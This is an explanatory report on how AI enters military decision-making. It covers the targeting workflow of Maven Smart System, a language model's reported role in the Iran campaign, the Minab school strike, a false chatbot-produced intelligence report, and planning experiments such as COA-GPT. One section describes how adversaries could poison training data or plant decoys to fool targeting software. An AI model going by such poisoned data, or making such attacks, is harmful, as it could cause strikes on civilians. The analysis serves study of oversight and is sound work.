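# AI in Military Decision Chains: How High It Should Go and How Far Human Oversight Should Extend

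## How military decisions are made and where AI enters them

In a large military organisation, sensors and people in the field send in reports, analysts interpret them, staff officers turn the interpretation into options, and a commander picks one and issues an order. Until recently, people did nearly all of the interpreting and weighing. Several armed forces now give parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that Ukraine has a system named Delta, Israel has two named Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. It did so through Maven Smart System, the best-known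 platform of this kind at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025). Most of the public evidence on these systems is American, so it makes sense to start with how the US military makes decisions.

### Levels of war and the chain of command

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a battery firing on a vehicle. At the operational level, a headquarters runs a campaign and decides over days or weeks which targets matter and where the ammunition goes. At the strategic level, a nation decides whether to fight, for what ends, and with which weapons.

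Mistakes happen at every level. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Churchill's Gallipoli campaign as examples at the highest level. Their tactical examples are NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A mistake at one level can also have effects at another. The Belgrade bombing was an error about one building, but it set off a diplomatic crisis between the United States and China.

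Authority passes between the levels along the chain of command, the succession of people authorised to give military orders. Under the US Code's section on *Combatant commands*, the American chain for operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters with a standing mission, often a region of the world, and with forces from several services. Its commander may organise and employ those forces and assign command functions to subordinates, who do the same with their own subordinates. Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but stay responsible for what others do with it, a rule that matters a good deal when software is involved.

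The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, is not in this chain. The Chairman advises the President and may pass orders along but has no command authority, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026). The arrangement was a compromise after the Second World War, when officials wanted the services to work together but feared an overmighty military. It initially caused problems because the chiefs of the individual services, who also lacked command authority, could influence operations under way through their administrative responsibilities for the combatant commands. After the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the deployment to Beirut in 1983, some observers blamed confusion over who was in charge, and in 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act to clarify the chain. The American military had therefore faced the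 problem of influence without command decades before anyone proposed a machine adviser.

### Staff work and the commander's decision

Commanders seldom work from raw reports. A commander in a hurry may decide alone, but a staff does the preparatory work for any large decision. In the US Army, the staff follows a set procedure called the military decision-making process. According to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members seek out information in their own fields, judge how it affects each course of action (a candidate plan put before the commander) and build it into their recommendations. The commander then makes the decision, since the staff's formal role is only to recommend.

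Some staff work is retrieval, such as finding every report that mentions a certain bridge. Writing that the enemy is preparing to cross the bridge, or that bombing it would be better than mining it, is a higher-order reasoning role, meaning work that frames, weighs or settles a military choice. The boundary is not sharp, since even a plain summary involves a judgement about what to leave out. The simple early steps also matter. The same handbook warns that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues, as one would expect when each step takes the previous one as given.

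### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose a satellite image taken during an air campaign shows vehicles beside a warehouse. An analyst labels them missile launchers. Colleagues check the label against intercepted radio traffic and older images, and if the evidence supports it, an officer nominates the warehouse as a target. These are the first steps of the kill chain, which runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result.

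The nomination for a planned air strike then enters the joint air tasking cycle. Planning takes 72 hours and a 24-hour day of flying follows, so the strike comes three or four days after a headquarters issues its guidance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle stage by stage and identify where a decision support system could help.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the staff produces | Where AI could enter |
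|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive with the commander's priorities | Outside their study, as mainly strategic planning |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | One current record in place of scattered spreadsheets and slides |
| Choice of weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | A match of weapons and aircraft to each target | Gathering data on weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling; planners keep the judgement |
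| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with choice of weapons | A master plan of attack | Scheduling of the kind parcel companies use |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its instructions | Automatic drafting |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves | Outside their study; existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Reports on damage | Faster reading of mission reports |

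Most of this is a proposal. The Air Force has AI tools for parts of the cycle, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that manages the whole cycle, and they think getting access to data is harder than writing the software. Some of the case for AI here rests on version control more than on machine reasoning. Headquarters hold different versions of the same spreadsheet, and a version error can cause a bomb to hit civilians or friendly troops.

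The larger attraction is speed. The 72-hour timeline dates back to the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two writers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly wait days to get a couple of dozen targets moved up the list. Urgent targets can take a faster route, but only a few aircraft stand ready for it.

In the warehouse example, AI analyses when it labels the vehicles or combines the image with the radio traffic. It recommends when it ranks the warehouse above other targets, or proposes a weapon and an aircraft. It is harder to notice where AI could decide. A filter that discards low-confidence reports decides which reports nobody will read. Allocation can also involve decisions, even though it looks like clerical work. Planners often cannot find the best match of weapon, aircraft and crew for every target, and a scheduling program that deals with this by leaving the warehouse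 until Thursday has made a choice a commander may care about.

### Language models, agents and autonomous weapons

The AI in these examples takes several forms, of which image recognition has been in wide military use the longest. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. It composes its answers, so a summary may contain a fluent sentence that has no basis in the original reports. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out several steps towards a goal and uses other software to do so. A chatbot would answer a question about the warehouse from the documents an analyst gave it, while an agent could search the databases, request a new image and draft the nomination, making a series of small choices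 that shaped the draft before anyone saw it.

A decision support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single agreed definition and describe six functions instead. Such a system

- takes in data of many kinds and keeps a current knowledge base,
- generates information suited to each user's role,
- lets users build their own displays and reports,
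- automates steps that carry out a decision,
- shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and
- exchanges data directly with existing military systems.

Decision-support software has a wide range of users. For an air defender, it might list approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them. For a combatant commander, it might point out unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest deterrents. Some systems also do more than support decisions. Once a person approves a target, Maven Smart System can send the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit.

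An autonomous weapon, in the usual American sense, can select and strike targets without further action by an operator once activated. No definition is universally accepted, as the news site Transformer explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, and the Red Cross concluded in 2019 that no clear technical line separates automated from autonomous systems. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons on condition that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice, an autonomous weapon applies force, while a decision support system gives information to a person or passes on an order that a person has approved.

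Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the action. These phrases fit single steps better than whole systems. The Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on, which left the crew on the loop. A person selects the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, and the drone can then complete the attack by itself. The human is in the loop for the selection but out of the loop for the strike, unless someone can still call the drone back.

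### How advice can settle an outcome

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Other US military leaders have given similar assurances, according to the news site Task & Purpose, although how far AI will enter the kill chain remains unsettled.

A promise of human control over the last step does not cover the earlier ones. Software might read 1,000 reports overnight, pass on 40 and put three possible targets at the top of a list. The officer who approves one of the three makes a real decision, perhaps a good one. But no human has read the other 960 reports, and the officer cannot tell from the list whether one of them would have changed the choice.

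Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe this as a drift from decision-maker to supervisor. The person keeps the authority to decide, but the system has already ranked, framed and narrowed the options, and the pace of operations leaves less time to reflect. They also worry that commanders may judge the effects of a strike through the same data systems that informed it. The software that classified the warehouse as a launcher site may then also report the launchers destroyed.

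Their essay is an argument and reports no measurements. It seems fair to object that human staffs also rank, frame and narrow information, and that no general has ever read all the reports. The difference is partly that a commander can question or replace a captain who drops a report, but has less recourse with a model. It is also partly one of scale, since headquarters that use the same model may all miss the same thing at once.

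*Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, welcomes the shift. It argues that operators under time pressure cannot give consistent answers to questions such as how much risk to civilians is tolerable. On this view, people exercise control mainly when they design the system and write doctrine and rules of engagement into it, and a human who steps in at the last moment cannot reliably make up for a bad design. Annett and Giordano also see authority moving back towards designers and the commanders who authorise use, but they fear that it ends up spread across so many people that nobody clearly answers for the result.

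Much of this disagreement depends on whether designers can foresee the situations their system will face. They probably can, to a large extent, if the system schedules aircraft, but the case is much weaker if it judges what an enemy government intends. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised in an earlier brief that armed forces should apply AI to narrow questions and leave judgements about an adversary's intent to humans.

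### The Marines' trial and O'Donnell's three questions

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, an American crisis-response force, spent much of 2024 in the Pacific, where it ran a fairly modest experiment with generative AI (AI that produces new text or images). James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review reported in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (2025) that the Marines used it both to collect intelligence and to interpret it.

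In DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*, Major Victor Castro said the unit used a model to summarise situation reports and similar material, on both classified and unclassified systems. Captain Kristin Enzenauer described a tool from the company Vannevar Labs that searched foreign media for mentions of the unit, and the staff presented its summaries to commanders roughly biweekly. Neither officer gave an error rate, so the trial is evidence that Marines found the tools useful but little evidence of how far anyone should trust them. The unit's commander, Colonel Sean Dynan, called it "the tip of the iceberg". In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced a contract giving all Marines access to Maven Smart System.

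On 15 April 2025, four days after his report on the trial, O'Donnell raised three questions in *Phase two of military AI has arrived*. The first was what the limits of a "human in the loop" are. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and that becomes harder as the software draws on more material than anyone could read.

He also asked whether AI makes it easier or harder to know what should be classified. Officials have traditionally judged secrecy one document at a time, but a model can combine thousands of harmless items into something sensitive, a problem officials call classification by compilation.

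His remaining question was how high up the decision chain AI should go. The Marines' summaries served as raw material for officers to think about, near the bottom of the chain. A year later, Central Command was using a language model in a war, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had announced a further study on what decision support could do at the strategic level.

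## From raw intelligence to a recommended target

Maven Smart System, the platform through which Central Command used Claude against Iran, grew out of a much narrower tool. When Project Maven began in 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the project's engineers hoped image-recognition models could alert them when something of interest appeared. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reports that the models worked but analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and pass results along in PowerPoint slides. The Maven team therefore sent engineers to work beside military users and built software around how they made decisions. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users in May 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the number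 above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### The steps of the workflow

Much about Maven is secret, but officials and reporters have described enough of it to show how a system of this kind processes a possible target. The example here is again the satellite image of vehicles beside a warehouse.

The image arrives along with drone video, intercepted communications (signals intelligence), commercial imagery and public sources. People used to decide which of this to look at, and they had to ignore most of it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Software removes much of that limit. It also makes the engineers' choice of which databases to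 connect more important, and few commanders will ever notice that choice.

In the next step, detection, an image-recognition model marks the vehicles and labels them missile launchers, usually with a confidence score. Analysts used to decide whether a shape on the screen was anything at all, and could stay undecided for a while, but now they start from the model's label.

Fusion means joining detections and reports that concern the same object or place. The software might link the launchers to a radio intercept from the same street and to a database entry that lists the warehouse as army property. Analysts used to judge whether such items belonged together and were independent. If the database entry rests on an older photograph of the same vehicles, there are fewer sources than there seem to be. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) describes a Palantir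 video in which Stanley said that staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. This wasted time and surely introduced mistakes, but it also gave several people a chance to notice that something did not fit.

A language model can then work through transcripts, field reports and old assessments. It can summarise them, answer an officer's questions and flag possible targets. People familiar with American operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude did this in the Iran war. Judging what the evidence amounts to used to be a person's job, so this is a higher-order reasoning role.

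The error rate of such a model in this work is hard to estimate. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates are a poor guide to how often a newer model makes mistakes when summarising reports it has been given, because the benchmark questions came without documents. Stanley's testimony contains no error rate for the military use.

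Ranking puts the warehouse above or below other candidates. Officers used to argue over the order, partly by debating what the commander wanted. A program has to be given these priorities in advance as weights, such as how much a launcher matters compared with a radar, or how much extra priority a fleeting target gets over one that will still be there next week. If a language model does the ranking, the weights may not exist in any form an officer could inspect.

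Pairing matches the target with a weapon. The software compares weapons by whether they are in range, available and able to destroy the building. Officials have described this step in less detail than the others. A planner doing it by hand would also look at the neighbourhood, and might choose a smaller bomb or a different hour because there is a market next door. The software can account for the market only if someone has recorded that it is there.

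People are still formally responsible for legal review and approval. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must keep civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology they use, and military lawyers called judge advocates advise them. The Pentagon also has civilian-harm teams, whose job is to map the civilians around a target and find safer ways to strike it. But a lawyer or commander mostly judges the file produced by the earlier steps. If the file describes the target as an army warehouse, they assess whether it is legal to strike an army warehouse. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

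### The campaign against Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The first-day figure is consistent with General Michael Kurilla's account of the system he built at Central Command, which he led before Admiral Cooper. According to Kurilla, the system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and Cooper was using it against Iran.

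These numbers may not all count the same thing. Drawing on the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first day, while other accounts give about the same number for targets struck. Generating a target may mean finding a new one in the data or moving a known site from a database up a list. The second seems more likely for fixed sites such as bases. Stanley also swore in a court declaration, quoted in Schogol's article, that AI had helped forces send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If both figures count the same thing, the first day accounted for about half the targets in the first four days.

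A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, since many people work in parallel and much of the list existed before the war started. But at that pace, far more files needed a lawyer and a commander than staffs had handled in earlier campaigns. Kurilla said that more data had created a need for more people to review targets.

Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later in the same testimony, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These are presumably different measurements, but he defined neither. He cited the number of targets struck as proof that the approach works, but said nothing about how many of them were the right targets.

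Claude's exact share of the work is not public. The claim that it flagged and ranked targets comes from press reports that cite anonymous sources, and Stanley credited Maven in testimony without naming Claude. Image models, ordinary database software and a language model all contribute to one list, so even staff might not be able to tell which one put a given site on it.

### Agents and options "within seconds"

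In Maven, as Stanley has described it, people move a detection from one stage to the next. The Pentagon wants AI agents to do more of that work. On 25 June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a project whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that people keep "supervisory roles".

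The announcement adds that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, although its agents will choose what to bring to a commander's attention. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, goes further and envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. The phrase "within seconds" describes how fast the options appear, not how long anyone will take to check them.

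Opinions differ on whether agents are ready for this. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation per token (a small unit of text) and must therefore fail on sufficiently complex tasks. The argument applies less well to an agent, which can work through many steps and hand calculations to other programs. The same article reports a more practical worry from a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project. Offices across the department were building their own agents, and the official thought tracking each one's performance would be a major challenge and governing them all nearly impossible. Stanley had told Congress in May that one Pentagon platform alone had deployed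 over 60,000 agents.

Agent Network's performance is unknown. The department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The counts of the dead differ:

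- The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.
- Bloomberg's figure is more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, in a story that appears as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.
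- Iranian state media give 168. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) applies that number to civilians of all kinds, whereas Lyngaas cited state media for at least 168 children.

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and agrees closely with Bloomberg's.

Preliminary findings in early March blamed outdated targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In September, Bloomberg published much more detail from anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation. The building had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it that way. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* sets out the timeline. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances,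 by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main target-development database. Others reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

The old entry then went into a very fast process. According to the officials in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, staff in earlier conflicts could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to identify old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence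 showed its software to be at fault. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

In May, Lyngaas still called AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials later said investigators had concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to it, along with bad intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and haste. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that any AI system chose the school by itself, and none of these accounts ties Claude to this target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes a similar distinction. All of this depends on anonymous officials. By October, the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, and Bloomberg learned of plans to withhold it until after the midterm elections. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026),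 a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, reports that the causes were still officially unexplained nearly three weeks after the vote and puts the dead at more than 170.

It is hard to tell how much difference the software made. Human reviewers working without Maven had missed the error for about seven years, and a slower staff with the same database might well have struck the same building. But a staff with hours to spend on the list might have pulled up a recent photograph, and seeing a playground in it could have been enough to reveal the error. The mismatch between what the software's users and its maker believed seems the most damning part. Central Command's people thought the software was checking for stale intelligence, while its maker thought this was someone else's job, so it seems nobody checked.

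Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

### The Chinese ship

The other well-known case comes from a single CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the many other retellings attribute the story to CNN, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

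Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in the spring of 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not catch the mistake, used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report. The military prepared to intercept the ship in the Middle East. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

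CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It seems more likely to have been a tool on a government network, since it drew on classified intelligence. A former senior official told CNN that such tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

The military was planning a boarding rather than an air strike, and nothing in these accounts involves Maven, but the error still arose at the language-model stage and passed to later stages, as one would fear. The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first, because officers assume that an analyst has weighed the sources behind any report in the standard format, and this report used that format without most of the weighing.

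A human check did stop the operation, which is some evidence in favor of current practice. But the published accounts give no reason for the closer look, so it is unclear whether a routine procedure worked or somebody happened to be suspicious. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before and that no joint guidelines exist for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

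### How bad data travels

Minab began with an outdated record and the ship with a false conclusion, but both looked like ordinary, current intelligence to the people at the end of the chain. The source and age of a judgement tend to get lost along the way. An analyst who classified a compound many years ago knew which photograph the judgement was based on. On a commander's screen, the same judgement is a map symbol identical to the one for a site that someone checked yesterday, unless the display also shows the age of the record.

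Fusion can make matters worse by making a label look better supported than it is. If two databases copied the compound's label from a third, a program that counts matching sources will find three. A language model asked to summarise them may well write that several sources confirm the site's military use. The ranking is then based on the label, so a school listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility is still prioritised as one.

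Speed increases the number of mistakes a force can make before it learns from the first, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that one record in a hundred is badly wrong and nobody catches the errors. A force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days, and has some chance to learn from the first mistake before the next. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about ten wrong targets on the first day.

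An enemy can also supply the bad data. Dummy vehicles have long fooled human analysts, but with software the enemy can study what the system is built to detect. If a system gives high scores to places where an image and a radio signal coincide, an enemy has reason to put a transmitter in a decoy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that corrupting an opponent's data could become a military strategy in its own right, since generative AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easy to produce. Military systems are more useful when they take in more data, so armed forces are under pressure to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, and an enemy can easily reach the public ones.

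Corrupted training data would be harder to detect. A model trained on doctored examples can make the same mistake on every image of a certain kind, in every headquarters that runs it, whereas a forged document misleads only the people who use it. There is no public evidence that this happened in the Iran war. The problem extends beyond the United States. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems, according to the same article, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find US bases. An attacker who means only to fool a targeting system may cause a strike on civilians or an escalation that neither side wanted.

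### Whether more automation would catch the errors

One response to Minab is to slow down and put people back into the workflow. Another, which deserves serious consideration, is that the workflow had too little automation or had it in the wrong places. The evidence that the building was a school had been in commercial images for years and was not hard to interpret. People failed to act on it because nobody can re-examine thousands of sites by hand in the run-up to a war, a task that software does easily and without fatigue.

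Such a check could run on every nomination before it reaches a lawyer. It would compare the coordinates with public maps and with lists of schools, hospitals and places of worship. It would compare the newest available image with the one used for the original classification, and search other intelligence systems for notes on the same location. It would flag any record that no one had confirmed in, say, the past two years. At Minab, the image comparison and the search would each have had a good chance of stopping the strike. The map check would have worked if any public map marked the school, which by then was operating openly.

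After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The functions have already found some anomalies, the person said. No figures are available on how many errors they miss or how often they raise false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because staff can look into every flag if a check flags 50 of 1,000 targets, but if it flags 400, people under pressure will start approving targets without looking into the flags.

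Public maps also have gaps, probably worst in the poor or closed countries where accurate maps would matter most. Anyone can edit some of them, so an enemy could label a launcher site as a clinic. These are reasons to have a flag send the target back to a person, and never to count the absence of a flag as evidence that a site is military. The check must also use different data from the original nomination, because a second model that consults the same outdated database will repeat the first one's errors.

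The harder objection comes from the Minab case, where some staff already believed that the software would catch stale intelligence and seem to have looked less carefully because of it. Software that really did catch it would be far better, but it could encourage the same automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Whether automated checks reduce mistakes overall therefore depends a good deal on whether commanders add them to the existing human reviews or use them as a reason to further cut those reviews, which the Pentagon had already been cutting before Minab.

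## Drafting and comparing plans for a commander

Once a headquarters knows where the enemy's launchers and depots are, it still has to decide what to do about them, in what order and with which units. Armed forces want AI for this work because a staff may need days to plan a large operation, while a language model can write something that looks like a plan in seconds. Plans are harder to check than targets, because no photograph can show whether a plan will work, whereas a recent one could have shown that the building in Minab was a school.

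### The planning steps and what AI does in each

The main work of the US Army's military decision-making process begins with mission analysis. The staff reads the order from higher headquarters and works out what it requires, how the terrain and the enemy limit the options, what is still unknown and what the plan must assume. It then develops several courses of action that should differ in substance, such as crossing a river at the nearest bridge or going around. Next it wargames each one in turns. One officer states what the friendly force does, another plays the enemy and responds, and the others record losses, shortages and the points at which the commander would have to make a decision. The staff then compares the courses of action by rating them against criteria such as speed or risk to civilians. The commander picks one, alters it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander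 approves a plan, the staff writes the orders.

Developers have proposed AI for nearly all of this planning work. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET brief, lists advertised uses that include generating and criticising courses of action, wargaming, and forecasting a plan's chance of success.

| Step | What an AI system takes in | What it gives back | What a staff could easily miss |
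|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The order, maps, intelligence reports, supply status | A list of tasks, limits and gaps | An assumption that the summary presents as a fact |
| Developing courses of action | The mission, terrain, forces and doctrine | Candidate plans with a task for each unit | Candidates that are all versions of one idea |
| Wargaming | A candidate plan and a model of the enemy | Losses, timings and points of failure | An enemy who does only what the modeller expected |
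| Comparison | Wargame results and the commander's criteria | Scores, a ranking or a probability of success | Weights that no officer chose |
| Decision and orders | The commander's choice and changes | Draft orders | A change that reaches the text but not the supply tables |

Probasco and colleagues report that the Russian military already uses algorithms, in a rigid, formulaic way, to size up forces and choose between plans. China's army has asked for proposals for a decision-making model for battalion and company commanders, and a NATO team is studying whether reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error against a score) could support decisions. Australian defence scientists wrote in 2020 that AI could not yet provide high-level strategy decisions, while a Russian text predicts that it will eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation.

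### COA-GPT, an early experiment

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), one of the best-documented experiments, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could write courses of action for a simulated battle. The model dates from late 2023 and is far weaker than current ones. Goecks and Waytowich, who both worked at the US Army's research laboratory, did not train the model further and put everything it needed into its prompt.

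The prompt described the model as a military commander's assistant and included excerpts from doctrine on six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and on offensive and defensive tasks. The mission was to move a force across a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in a corner of the map. The prompt gave the coordinates of four bridges and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. The model therefore started with perfect intelligence about the enemy, which no real staff has.

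It returned a name for the plan, a short description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. A unit could be ordered only to move to a point and attack whatever it met on the way, or to engage one particular enemy unit. Software drew the plan on a map for a person to review.

The battle took place in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. The enemy followed a script. Its ground units took up fixed positions at three crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

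Goecks and Waytowich then gave human feedback in two rounds, using the same wording for every plan. In the first, they told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they told it to assign only the scout unit to one bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. These instructions are fairly detailed, so any later improvement partly reflects the human's tactical ideas and the model's ability to follow them.

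The scoring rules amount to a short formula:

score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost)

The formula subtracts as much for losing a unit as it adds for destroying one, but a commander without reserves might refuse that trade. It also has no term for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and ran each ten times. Even without feedback, the version that used only text scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the average and made results more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, destroyed the most enemy units and lost the fewest friendly ones. COA-GPT lost the most friendly units. Goecks and Waytowich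 suggest this was because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the expert and the earlier AI systems could redirect units throughout the battle.

The fifty runs provide less evidence than they seem to, because the game is mostly deterministic. Most of the variation came from differences between plans, and there were only five plans per version. The experiment shows reasonably well that a general language model could write orders a simulator would accept and adjust them on request, but it is weak evidence of how good the plans would be against a thinking opponent.

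### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has since compared software with working officers. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings companies and military crews together in Las Vegas for about two weeks at a time. The companies write software for one part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force coding team worked with American and Canadian crews. The teams' software had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. Crews ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release,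 reports that average decision time fell sevenfold, that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and that its errors were on par with human ones. Since crews always used the software second, practice may explain part of the gain.

The second experiment, that summer, involved choosing the best available weapon to destroy a known target. Seven teams took part, six of them from companies. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The release describes accuracy as on par with human performance and says that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations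 from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

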